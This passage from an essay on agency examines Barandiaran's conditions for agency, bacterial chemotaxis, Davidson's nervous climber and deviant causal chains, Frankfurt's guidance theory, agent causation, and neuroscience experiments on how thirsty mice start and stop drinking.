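The second condition needs an account of what makes a system the active source of an interaction. The 1943 classification counted a system as active only if it supplied the energy, which made a soaring bird passive. Barandiaran and colleagues reject that test because of a similar case, a bird gliding on the wind. The wind supplies most of the energy, but the bird steers with small wing movements, so gliding toward a target is something the bird does.

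They also reject a statistical test that identifies the active party as the one whose changes best predict what happens next. When one person dives off a cliff and another falls, only the dive is an action. But gravity and air resistance act on both people, so measurements of the two descents would look much the same after the first fraction of a second.

Instead they say that an agent modulates its coupling with the environment, meaning that it changes the conditions under which the two affect each other. They express this in three equations, which one can write as follows:

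- d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), over a limited time *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical: the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both, as the diver's body and the air do during the fall. The third equation is asymmetrical because the agent's state changes some of the conditions, *p*, and the environment typically does not. The diver starts out standing on rock. A few muscle movements (changes in *S*) replace that condition with free fall (a change in *p*), and the first two equations then describe what follows. Because of the limit *T*, the diver can have control at the edge and very little on the way down.

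For the bird, *p* would include the angle of its wings, and for the bacterium, the direction in which its flagella turn. That direction depends on the amount of phosphate-carrying CheY inside the cell. Sugar outside the cell affects *S* through the first equation, so the environment still influences the flagella, but only through the cell's own state.

The weakness of this account is that someone has to decide what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is often the modeller's choice. The equations also fit a thermostat, whose switch changes whether the heater is warming the room. Only the requirements about boundaries and norms exclude the thermostat.

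Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Does it define its own boundary? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
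| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism influences its chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas does not qualify because only the container holds it together. In passive osmosis, water or dissolved substances cross the cell's membrane without the cell controlling the flow. This may give the cell just what it needs, but the cell did not bring it about. Similarly, the kitten gets the warmth it needs because its mother warms it.

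The tremor, by contrast, starts in the patient's own body, which also supplies the energy, so it would count as active under the 1943 classification. But the shaking serves no norm of the patient's, so, like the pounding heart in Aristotle's account, it is not her own doing. These verdicts apply to particular interactions, so the same patient is an agent when she picks up a cup.

### Does the bacterium swim because it needs food?

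The last row of the table specifies a bacterium whose metabolism, the chemistry by which it feeds and rebuilds itself, influences its swimming. For a long time biologists thought that *E. coli* was not like this. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments that separated what attracts the cell from what feeds it. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list his main findings:

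- Some chemicals that the bacteria readily use as food do not attract them.
- Some chemicals that they cannot use do attract them.
- Chemicals still attract them when usable food is already present.
- Attractants compete with each other if they have similar structures, but not otherwise.
- Some mutants no longer swim toward certain attractants but can still feed on them.

Adler concluded that metabolizing an attractant was neither required nor sufficient for chemotaxis. The cell swims toward whatever binds to its receptors in the right way. Competition between similar chemicals supports this, since molecules of similar shape would compete for the same receptor.

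Adler's experiments are awkward for the idea that an unmet need moves the bacterium. Barandiaran writes that a cell swimming toward nutrients has compelling "reasons" to do so, because "It needs to eat." The need may explain why bacteria have these receptors, since ancestors that found food left more descendants. But it does not explain why a particular cell in Adler's experiments extended a particular run. In Dretske's terms, the need is part of the structuring cause, and the trigger is a molecule that may have no food value.

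It is also unclear whether Adler's bacterium meets the third condition. Barandiaran and colleagues require the change in the interaction to help maintain the system, and swimming toward a useless chemical does not. They could say that the mechanism usually helps and that agents can fail. But they also want the agent to act as a whole, without one subsystem in control, and they leave open whether agency includes behaviour such as a reflex, which benefits the organism but operates independently of the rest of it. A receptor pathway that responds the same way whether or not the cell is starving looks much like a reflex.

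Later experiments showed that movement does depend on need in some bacteria. Egbert and colleagues describe *Azospirillum brasilense*, which does not respond to inedible imitations of its attractants. If experimenters block its ability to use one food, it stops swimming toward that food but still swims toward others. If it already has another usable food, none of the attractants tested draws it. Even *E. coli* is a mixed case. Adler found that glycerol, which it can eat, did not attract it, but later researchers found that similar amounts did. Its movement toward oxygen also depends on its metabolism.

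Egbert and colleagues built a computer simulation to find out how little machinery such behaviour needs. Their model cell has no receptors. It takes in an energy source and a raw material, and uses them to make a catalyst that speeds up its own production. The catalyst decays, so without supplies the process dies out. The catalyst affects movement only by making tumbling more likely, in proportion to the amount present. A poorly fed cell therefore makes long runs in random directions, while a well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays roughly in place.

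Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square, with food concentrated at one point, and the cells gathered around the food. When the researchers added a second food everywhere, the cells mostly stayed where they were. In another run, cells gathered around two different foods in two corners. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that made one food unusable, and the cells left that corner but not the other. A poison that interfered with metabolism also drove cells away, although they could detect it only through its effect on them.

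In this model, unmet need drives movement, as the definition of agency requires. The cell moves because its metabolism is running low, and it nearly stops once its metabolism has recovered. But need does not direct the movement. The cell wanders at random until it happens upon food, whereas Adler's bacterium climbs a gradient regardless of need.

The simulation shows that a mechanism like this could work, but it doesn't show that bacteria have it. Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the behaviour they wanted to study, and their simulated cells use no energy to swim. In real bacteria, fumarate is a candidate for the catalyst's role. It is a product of ordinary metabolism that acts directly on the flagellar motor, making clockwise rotation, and so tumbling, more likely.

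Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, used another model to show that a cell responding only to its surroundings can't keep itself alive in some conditions, and neither can a cell responding only to its metabolism. A simple switch can combine the two mechanisms. *E. coli* shows signs of having both, so whether it swims out of need may depend on which one is controlling its flagella at the time.

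### Agency without representation

The philosopher Tyler Burge defends a more permissive view. He holds that agency is more basic than perception or belief, and that very simple organisms have it without representing anything. One of his examples is the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. Burge counts this swimming as an act of the organism because it is coordinated, serves a biological function and comes from the organism as a whole.

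Burge denies that such creatures perceive. Their senses register a stimulus, but perception requires picking out a feature of the world despite changes in the stimulus, as when we see a plate stay the same size while it moves away. On this view, *E. coli* could be a primitive agent even if Adler was right about it. Its swimming has the function of finding food, including when it swims toward a useless chemical.

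Many philosophers would find this too generous. If coordinated movement with a biological function is enough for agency, the white blood cells in a person's body may be agents too. Ball describes a film of one chasing a bacterium between red blood cells and finally engulfing it. He notes that some people reserve agency for deliberate intention, perhaps even consciousness, and asks whether it might at least require a nervous system. A critic can accept everything biologists say about chemotaxis and still object that calling it agency hides the difference between a cell that responds to sugar and a person who decides to eat.

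In *Agency* (2026), the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie points out that philosophers have usually taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to describe simpler forms of agency except by what they lack. Saying that the bacterium lacks intentions doesn't distinguish it from a pebble, which lacks them too. The three conditions do distinguish the two, and they also rule out some things that keep themselves going. Barandiaran excludes tornadoes, for example, because a tornado sustains its own pattern for a while but can do nothing to survive when the weather changes.

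Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, suggest that researchers disagree partly because they have different levels of agency in mind. Their paper describes four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining for oneself what to do. Discussions of free will and responsibility usually concern the fourth. A bacterium climbing a food gradient would belong at or near the first.

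Ohmura and colleagues' own model is of the fourth level and has two sets of laws. The lower level is made up of continuous physical quantities, such as the states of nerve cells. The upper level is a list of symbols that forms an equation the lower level has to satisfy. For instance, the equation might be *XY* = *YX*, which means that applying two operations, *X* and *Y*, gives the same result in either order. The difference between the two sides is the error. Feedback at the lower level reduces the error, and the system settles once it is gone. When the upper level rewrites the equation, a new error appears and movement begins again. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law that rewrites the equation with the "I" that starts an action.

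The model clearly explains how movement starts and stops, since a new goal starts it and meeting that goal ends it. The model is less convincing about whose goal it is. Ohmura and colleagues say that the list of symbols can change independently of the lower level, but in a physical machine something has to store the list, and a description that included the store would again have a single set of laws. A thermostat with a timer comes close to this arrangement, since it changes its own setting at seven in the morning and the heater responds. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system could determine "meaningful" goals from within. By contrast, the bacterium's own survival gives it something to succeed or fail at, but it cannot set itself a new goal.

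## A climber whose wish makes him lose his grip

A person can want something, move because they want it, and get it, yet still not have acted. Donald Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973) describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

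By the definition of agency, the climber seems to have acted. His goal is unmet in all three senses, because the weight is there, he knows it is, and he feels it. Locke thought that this sort of uneasiness moves people. The movement starts inside him, since nobody jogs his arm or cuts the rope. It brings about the state he wanted and ends once the rope is gone.

The climber's unmet goal sets off the movement of his hand, but neither the goal nor anything else directs that movement, which only happens to end where he wanted. An equally strong fear of something else, such as a falling rock, could have loosened his hold in the same way. An agent is supposed to move because its goal is unmet, and the trouble is that "because" also covers movements like this one, which the goal only sets off.

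Aristotle's account doesn't exclude the case either. He could say that a pounding heart is not the animal's own doing because it does not come from a desire for it to pound, but the climber's movement does come from a desire that it satisfies. One could add that the climber also wants to loosen his hold as a means of getting rid of the weight. Davidson replies that this would not help, since one would still have to explain how this desire caused him to loosen his hold.

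### The causal theory of action

Davidson's example was a problem for his own theory. On the causal theory of action, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. In Davidson's early version, these states are a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it, which together make up the person's reason for acting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains why the reason has to be a cause. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a cream soda and believes he can get one there, but that is not why he goes. Either desire would make sense of the trip. According to Davidson, the difference is that only the desire for a haircut caused it. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish the desire Larry acts on from the one he doesn't. Some point out that Larry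 would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair. They hold that Larry's purpose makes these claims true, without any causal relation between his desire and his movements.

An older objection was that a desire cannot cause an action because the two are logically connected, whereas a cause must be separate from its effect. For example, nobody can intentionally signal a turn without intending to signal one. But the same argument would show that the sun cannot cause sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are still separate.

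But a movement caused by a reason is not always an intentional action. In a later essay, "Intending", Davidson describes a cook who wants a tasty stew and believes that sage would improve it. The cook might put in sage thinking it was parsley, or because somebody jogged his hand. So we have to add that he put in the sage because of his reasons. Reasons can also cause a movement through a freak chain of events, so Davidson adds that they must cause it "in the right way". He admits that this leaves the account incomplete. In his first paper on the subject, he believed he could explain the phrase without circularity, but he had given up hope of that by the time he wrote about the climber.

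Many later defenders of the theory give the main causal role to intentions. A person may want clean teeth and believe she must visit the dentist to get them, yet stay at home until she intends to go. In what the philosopher David Velleman called the standard story of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. Adding an intention does not solve the climber's case, because he could form the intention to let go and be so horrified at having formed it that he loses his grip.

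Philosophers call such freak routes deviant causal chains. Some chains become deviant only after the person has acted. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally but did not kill his enemy intentionally. One common solution is to say that a person brings about a result intentionally only if it comes about roughly as they planned.

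Di Nucci (2013) argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that this solution only invites new examples. Suppose the plan was for the bullet to hit the victim in the chest. It does, but a bulletproof vest stops it, and the impact knocks her onto a knife. A more detailed plan would exclude the knife, but one could then invent another accident, and people do not make endlessly detailed plans. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the problem of the pigs. He thought the climber's problem could not be solved, because the causal chain goes wrong before the climber has done anything.

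### Attempts to describe the right way

The philosopher Alfred Mele has proposed that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. In the climber's case, nervousness comes between the intention and the loosening of his hold. But something always comes between an intention and a moving hand. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that, according to anatomists, we directly move certain muscles, nerves and "animal spirits" rather than the limb itself. Mele's defenders could reply that the action begins with the first nerve signals, before the hand moves. But a nervous tremor also begins with nerve signals, so they would still have to explain why the tremor's signals are not the beginning of letting go.

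John Bishop and others look instead at whether the movement is sensitive to what the agent intends. A nervous spasm would have opened the climber's hand in the same way even if he had intended to open only two fingers, or if the rope had been stickier. Somebody letting go on purpose would have adjusted to both. This resembles the test that the mouse on the ice passes and the thermostat fails, because both tests depend on what the system would have done if things had been different.

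An outcome can be sensitive to an agent's intention without being under the agent's control. Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots at Jen and an invisible superhero grabs the bullet in mid-air and guides it exactly where Ian meant it to go. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero killed Jen and Ian did not. If the superhero would have followed any other plan of Ian's just as faithfully, the bullet's path would also be fully sensitive to Ian's intention. A causal theorist could exclude causal chains that run through someone else's decisions, but that exclusion relies on the idea of agency that the theory is meant to explain.

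Markus Schlosser proposes another version of this approach, in which an intention must cause the movement because of its content, meaning what it is an intention to do. The climber's nervousness has no such content, so it cannot pass the content on to his hand. Torbjörn Tännsjö objects that ordinary actions also include parts that do not respond to content. When someone kicks a ball, for example, many small movements of the leg just happen. Schlosser's defenders can reply that the kick is intentional and the small movements are not. But this reply allows a step without content to be part of a genuine action, so they still need to explain why nervousness cannot be such a step.

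Kieran Setiya offers a different repair, holding that when someone acts intentionally, the desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object". In Davidson's example, the desire makes the climber loosen his hold but does not go on to guide the movement. Joshua Shepherd similarly places the fault in the causal pathways that normally make an agent's behaviour flexible.

The important word in Setiya's proposal is "guide". Suppose that the climber's want persists and keeps his hands trembling until the last of the rope has slipped through. The want sustains the movement from beginning to end, but he is still not letting go on purpose, because nothing corrects the movement. The trembling would not free the rope if it caught on his glove, or stop if he changed his mind. An account of guidance therefore has to include something like the feedback that keeps a torpedo on course.

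### Frankfurt on guidance

Harry Frankfurt had made guidance the centre of his own account in *The problem of action* (1978). He denies that a particular kind of causal history is part of what makes something an action, though he does not deny that actions have causes. *Frankfurt’s Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* sets out his complaint that, under a theory limited to earlier causes, a person might lose all connection with the movements of his body at the moment his action begins. The climber comes close to being such a person.

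Frankfurt's criterion is whether the person guides the movement while it is happening. He first defines purposive behaviour as behaviour that is adjusted to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course. Whatever created the need for an adjustment must not also explain why the adjustment occurs. For example, a gust of wind may push a cyclist to the left, but the gust alone doesn't explain why she steers back to the right. The explanation also requires a separate mechanism that is ready to correct her course.

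An action is purposive behaviour that the agent guides. When the light fades, a person's pupils dilate and keep adjusting to the level of light. This movement is purposive in Frankfurt's sense, but it is not an action, because a mechanism in the eye guides it, rather than the person.

A person can guide a movement without doing anything to it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. He still guides the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so fairly effectively. Di Nucci points out that this keeps the account from being circular. If controlling a movement were always a further action, we could not use control to explain what an action is.

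The driver coasting downhill is a difficult case for the definition of agency. Gravity moves the car, and he has no unmet goal to act on because the car is already going as he wants. In feedback terms, the error is zero all the way down the hill. He is still an agent because he would respond if the error stopped being zero. The woman who puts on her coat before going out into the snow is also already meeting her goal, but she does something to keep it met, while the driver only needs to be ready to act.

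The guidance requirement also correctly implies that the climber's loss of grip was not an action, because he could not stop his hand from opening or slow it down. Aristotle's argument about fire leads to the same conclusion, since he held that whatever moves itself must be able to stop itself.

Suppose, however, that the climber's grip begins to slip from nerves, and he notices and could easily tighten it again, but lets the rope run out because this suits him. He did not start the movement, but he seems responsible for it as an agent from the moment he takes charge of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Setiya argues that guidance without initiation can be enough for intentional agency. If he is right, "self-initiated" does not belong in the definition of an agent, although most actions are self-initiated. One could answer that this climber merely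 fails to stop something that is happening to him, but that answer is less convincing if he feeds the rope out evenly to keep it from snagging.

Frankfurt thought that guidance is not peculiar to people. When a spider walks along the ground, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not move them. In the lecture course *Mind and Reality*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill reconstructs the argument that Frankfurt builds on this contrast:

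1. Spiders' lives contain both actions and mere happenings.
2. The contrast between the two is the same in spiders as in people.
3. Spiders do not have intentions.
4. So intentions cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in people.

Butterfill thinks the second step is the easiest to attack. A causal theorist can accept that walking spiders and walking people have something in common and still hold that intentional action is a special kind of agency that needs its own explanation. Schlosser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* (2019), suggests reading the causal theory this way, which would make it compatible with the simple agency of bacteria. The third step is also weaker than it looks. Butterfill once told students that no amount of research would show that spiders have intentions, and later added "oops!" to the remark.

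Butterfill raises two further questions for Frankfurt about what guidance is and when it belongs to the agent. A web guides the steps of a spider walking on it, and if someone straps you to an exercise bike and turns the wheels, the bike guides your legs. The same difficulty arises inside the body. The mechanism that adjusts the pupil is part of the person, so Frankfurt needs to explain why its guidance is not the person's. His account is an improvement because it considers the whole course of a movement instead of its start, but it still leaves the old uncertainty about what counts as "in the system itself".

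Some philosophers look for the answer in what agents know. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes recent theories that build on Frankfurt's guidance and recommends Elizabeth Anscombe's approach. Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A man pumping water can say why his arms are going up and down, and if he did not know he was pumping, he would not be pumping intentionally. This cannot be the whole difference, because the climber can also feel his hand opening without looking, and Anscombe says we know the position of our limbs without observation. She adds that an agent's knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas the climber's knowledge that his hand is opening does nothing to make it open.

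### Does the causal theory leave out the agent?

E. J. Lowe and others regard deviant causal chains as a symptom of a deeper fault in the causal theory of action. If an action is only a movement with the right causes, wants and beliefs seem to cause a person's movements without the person doing anything. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

Velleman presented one version in 1992. He observed that people can disown the motives that move them. A man may let go of the rope on purpose, out of a wish he despises and does not regard as his own. The wish causes the action, but in Velleman's view such attitudes do not "add up to the agent's being involved". He did not want to add a new kind of cause, so he looked for a mental state that nobody can disown and that could therefore play the agent's role. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

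Mele, defending the causal theory, replied that a desire cannot be the agent because desires do not deliberate, decide or act. The agent is the human being. A man who acts on a wish he despises still takes part in his action, though half-heartedly. Mele suggested that Velleman had found a "shrinking agent" rather than a disappearing one. This seems right about the man who lets go on purpose, but not about the climber who loses his grip, since he does not take part at all.

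Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, makes the more sweeping objection that people are missing from the standard story, however many mental states one adds to it. She begins with cases in which somebody does something intentionally without moving, such as refraining from taking a chocolate or letting the telephone ring. In these cases there is no bodily movement for the person's desires to cause. A woman who wants revenge on a producer might spoil the show by drugging the star or by not turning up. The explanation is the same either way, and it explains why she did something, not why a movement occurred.

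Hornsby also distinguishes a person's moving her foot from the movement of the foot. When a driver brakes, her action is moving her foot, and the foot's movement is only something she produces. Hornsby argues that the standard story leaves out both the action and the person who performs it, because it identifies actions with bodily movements.

Causal theorists have an answer to the cases without movement. Randolph Clarke argues that someone who intentionally refrains usually has an intention not to act, and that this intention has an important causal role. Causal theorists can also say that mentioning a woman's desire already mentions the woman. Hornsby anticipates this reply and says it still hides the woman's ability to bring things about. The two sides disagree about what the climber lacks. Hornsby says he is not exercising his ability to move his hand. A causal theorist can agree, and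 add that exercising an ability consists in having one's intentions guide one's movements. Hornsby denies that any such reduction could succeed, but her examples show only that the simplest version of the standard story is too narrow.

Agent-causal theorists restore the agent by making it a cause in its own right. Timothy O'Connor holds that an agent, which persists through time, can cause something in a way that doesn't reduce to one event causing another. He and Lowe both deny that an agent's power to start an action reduces to its being moved by reasons or intentions. On their view, a person can even start an action for no reason, a possibility that psychologists have tried to study in the laboratory. Acts of will are also central to Lowe's version. Agent causation is the most literal reading of "self-initiated", since the agent itself starts the movement, rather than something in it.

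Schlosser lists several objections to this kind of causation. In 1952 the philosopher C. D. Broad argued that it doesn't explain an action's timing. The climber has existed for years, so his existence cannot explain why he would let go now. If a recent change in him explains it, that change looks like the cause. Another objection is that things have their causal powers because of their properties, which would turn causation by the agent back into causation by events involving the agent. Davidson thought that citing the agent as the cause explains nothing. In the climber's case, the theory correctly implies that his nerves loosened his hold and he did not, but it offers no independent way to find out which was the cause.

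Hornsby rejects this theory too. The driver causes the car to stop, and her causing it to stop is her action. Saying that she also causes her action adds an unnecessary cause.

Helen Steward extends the idea of an agent as a source of movement to animals in general. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that when an animal acts, it settles how its body will move, which earlier events had left open. She has also argued that an action is a process the agent has to guide as it unfolds, and that no chain of separate events can capture this. *Notes to Agency* replies that several causal theorists, including Mele and Bishop, have explained guidance in terms of events, and that the dispute over where an agent's control resides is largely verbal. But the dispute over whether action requires an open future is substantive. If the past had already fixed every movement a spider would make,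 Steward would have to deny that the spider acts, whereas Frankfurt could still distinguish the spider's walking from a boy pulling its legs.

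## A thirsty mouse that drinks and stops

Frankfurt and Setiya both hold that an action needs guidance for as long as the movement lasts. Neuroscientists can look for a possible source of that guidance in a thirsty mouse. They know which brain cells make the mouse drink, and they can record those cells' activity from the first lick to the last. They can also switch the cells on or off and see how this affects the drinking.

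### From concentrated blood to a search for water

A mouse that has gone without water overnight has lost more water than salt, so its blood is more concentrated. Researchers can produce the same state quickly by running strong salt water into an animal's veins. According to *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation*, animals begin to drink once this has raised the concentration of dissolved particles by about 10 milliosmoles per kilogram of water, or roughly 3 per cent.

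Most of the brain lies behind a barrier that keeps out many substances in the blood. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes two small structures in the forebrain that lack this barrier, so their neurons can respond directly to the concentration of the blood. They are the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis. Animals with damage to the organum vasculosum do not drink in response to the salt. Both structures send signals to the median preoptic nucleus, which combines them and connects to many other parts of the brain.

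The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the idea of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood concentration within narrow limits. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the process starts when the current state differs from a fixed internal reference value. This is negative feedback, and some responses to dehydration need little more than that. For example, the brain releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys excrete less water. But the kidneys can only save water, so the mouse has to find more to replace what it has lost, and the actions this takes vary from place to place.

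The psychologist Clark Hull proposed a link between bodily needs and such flexible behaviour in *Principles of Behavior*, published in 1943, the same year as the essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. In his theory, a need such as a lack of water creates a drive, an unpleasant state that makes the animal active. Whatever the animal is doing when the drive falls becomes more likely the next time the drive rises. The drive therefore makes the animal search, and earlier reductions of the drive guide how it searches. Locke had also held that uneasiness moves people to act, and Hull added that relief teaches them what to do.

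### Mice that work to switch off thirst

*Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive* (Allen, DeNardo and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments that supported Hull's theory, which had long been out of favour. The researchers used mice genetically modified so that neurons active after 48 hours without water could be permanently marked. They gave the marked neurons in the median preoptic nucleus a light-sensitive protein, so that pulses of light through an optical fibre would make them fire.

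Mice that had already drunk all they wanted began drinking soon after the light came on, and stopped when it went off. They drank more when the light pulsed faster. Mice that had learned to press a lever for water also began pressing it, so the light did not simply trigger licking. The same neurons could lead to different movements, depending on how the mouse had learned to get water.

In another test, the light pulsed constantly, and each lever press stopped it for 20 seconds but delivered no water. Over several half-hour sessions, five mice learned to press vigorously and kept pressing to the end of each session. They pressed more when the light pulsed faster. Five control mice, whose marked neurons were unrelated to thirst, did not learn to press. Because the light came back on after each break, the thirsty mice always had a reason to press again.

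This comes close to directly testing Hull's claim about reward, because pressing gave the mice only a pause in the activity of their thirst neurons. Medical Xpress' *Research uncovers the neurons that drive thirst* (2017) reports Allen's conclusion that animals drink to "feel less bad". Allen told Yale Scientific that the work gave a neural basis to a "long-discarded theory". *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* (2017) reports that the activity of thirst neurons in the subfornical organ is also aversive.

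The experiment is weaker evidence for Locke, who was describing something people feel. Mice avoided the light and worked to escape it, as an animal in discomfort would, but a machine could do both without feeling anything. The experiment also doesn't show that relief is the only thing that makes water rewarding. Allen and colleagues leave open how much the attraction of water itself adds to the effect.

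### The minute after the first lick

A thirsty animal usually stops drinking long before its blood has recovered, even if a discrepancy in the blood started the drinking. Water takes tens of minutes to pass from the gut into the blood.

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, studied what makes a thirsty mouse stop drinking. They gave neurons in the subfornical organ of five mice a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. After a night without water, the neurons were highly active. Their activity began to fall at the first lick and had dropped sharply within a minute. It stopped falling whenever a mouse paused. The mice stopped drinking when the activity had returned to its level before the night without water. Yet blood taken from mice five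 minutes after they regained access to water was still as concentrated as before they drank.

The timing alone could have been a coincidence, so the researchers also used light to silence the neurons in dehydrated mice. The mice did not drink during the silencing, and began to drink on average 113 seconds after it ended. Silencing these neurons is therefore enough to stop a mouse from drinking, even when it needs water.

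Zimmerman and colleagues then tried to find out what quiets the neurons during normal drinking:

| What the mouse received | Effect on its thirst neurons |
|---|---|
| Sight of water it could not reach | None |
| An empty bottle, which it licked several hundred times | None |
| Water | Activity fell quickly and stayed low |
| Strong salt water | Activity fell just as quickly, then began to rise after about a minute |
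| Cold, dry metal in the mouth | Activity fell quickly |
| Dry food | Activity rose, before the blood became more concentrated |

Neither expecting water nor licking was enough to produce the signal, so it seems to come from liquid in the mouth or throat. Cold metal and salt water can also produce it, even though the metal supplies no water and salt water makes the shortage worse. The effect of cold may explain why sucking ice relieves people's thirst so quickly.

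The later rise after salt water suggested a second signal from further down the digestive tract. In *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation* (2019), Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues put fluids straight into the stomachs of mice through a tube. Water quieted the thirst neurons after about 105 seconds, still before any detectable change in the blood, and salt water excited them. The effect depended on how concentrated the fluid was, so a full stomach alone could not explain it. Cutting branches of the vagus nerve, which runs between the gut and the brain, greatly weakened the effect.

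Dehydrated mice that had received water directly into the stomach did not drink when they were then offered some. But when the researchers kept the thirst neurons active with light, mice drank despite having the same amount of water in their stomachs. In mice with salt already in their stomachs, the thirst neurons quieted while the mice drank pure water and became active again when they paused. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the gut determines whether the quick relief from the mouth will last.

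*Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals* traces the signal from gulping and the signal from the gut to separate groups of inhibitory neurons in the brain. A drinking mouse gets a first estimate from its mouth within seconds and a check from its gut about two minutes later, both before its blood recovers.

### A forecast ends the drinking

The mouse stops drinking while its body is still short of water, so its goal is still unmet in the first of the three senses. It stops because of a forecast that the water it has already swallowed will be enough. If meeting a goal means that the goal state has come about, then the claim that an agent stops when it meets its goal is false of the mouse. The claim may still be true in the second or third sense, since the mouse has something like a belief that it has had enough, or no longer feels thirsty.

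The mouse also controls its intake better by stopping on a forecast. If it waited for its blood to recover, it would keep drinking for tens of minutes and then absorb far more water than it needed. Late feedback causes overshooting, as oversized corrections do in the torpedo.

The stronger claim could still hold if we describe the goal differently. Perhaps the mouse's goal is only to swallow a certain amount, or to quiet its thirst neurons, and it stops because it has done so. On this view the mouse makes no forecast, and restoring the blood is merely why evolution gave mice such a goal.

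Recent experiments count against this. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) used sham drinking, a procedure in which an animal drinks but does not absorb the water. At first, sham drinking quieted the thirst neurons much as real drinking does. The effect was proportional to the amount drunk and lasted for tens of minutes. It required water to pass through the mouth; licking or swallowing alone was not enough. The effect faded with repeated sham drinking, apparently because the animals learned that the water they drank no longer reached the body.

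The signal from the mouth lost its effect when rehydration stopped following it, as one would expect if the signal were a forecast of rehydration. If the goal were only to swallow a certain amount, swallowing that amount should have kept quenching the animals' thirst. Liu and colleagues conclude that the quick quenching of thirst is a learned prediction of the body's future state. The animals' forecast can be wrong and experience can correct it, though this does not show that they have beliefs in any rich sense.

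*The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, describes similar results for neurons in the median preoptic nucleus of rats, including the gradual weakening. It also extends the idea to food. Signals from the mouth begin helping to end a meal before food reaches the stomach, and they depend on detecting calories rather than sweetness alone. Several of the thirst experiments come from Zachary Knight's laboratory at the same university, so replication elsewhere would strengthen the case.

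*Drinking microstructure analysis of direct controls of water intake* (2026) supports the view that stopping needs its own explanation. Researchers made rats thirsty with salt water or with either of two drugs. Larger doses made the rats drink in more bursts, but the bursts did not get longer and the licking within them did not get faster. The study concludes that these treatments act mainly on the processes that end drinking, rather than on how pleasant the water is.

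A forecast can also make a mouse start drinking. In the 2016 experiments, the thirst neurons of hungry mice grew more active from the beginning of a meal and levelled off within 15 minutes, before the food had made their blood more concentrated. Silencing the neurons made the mice drink much less with their food. Eating and drinking also change vasopressin release before the blood changes (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021, *Predicting changes in osmolality*).

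Drinking during a meal is like putting on a coat before going out into the snow, because in both cases the shortage lies in the future. But the mouse's thirst neurons are already active, and Allen's experiments suggest that such activity is unpleasant. At least in mice, then, a forecast of a lack may produce uneasiness in the present, which supports Locke's possible reply about the coat.

### Hunger that outlasts its signal

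The best-known hunger neurons are the AgRP neurons, which are named after a protein they make and lie in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. They become more active when a mouse goes without food. Activating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and mice without them may starve. Researchers long assumed that these neurons drove eating until food had restored the levels of hormones and nutrients in the blood.

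Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, found instead that putting a pellet of ordinary food in a fasted mouse's cage lowered the signal recorded from these neurons by 37 per cent within five minutes. On average, 96 per cent of the fall came before the first bite. Peanut butter that the mice could see and smell but not eat also reduced the neurons' activity. A rubber stopper of similar size to the pellet had little effect.

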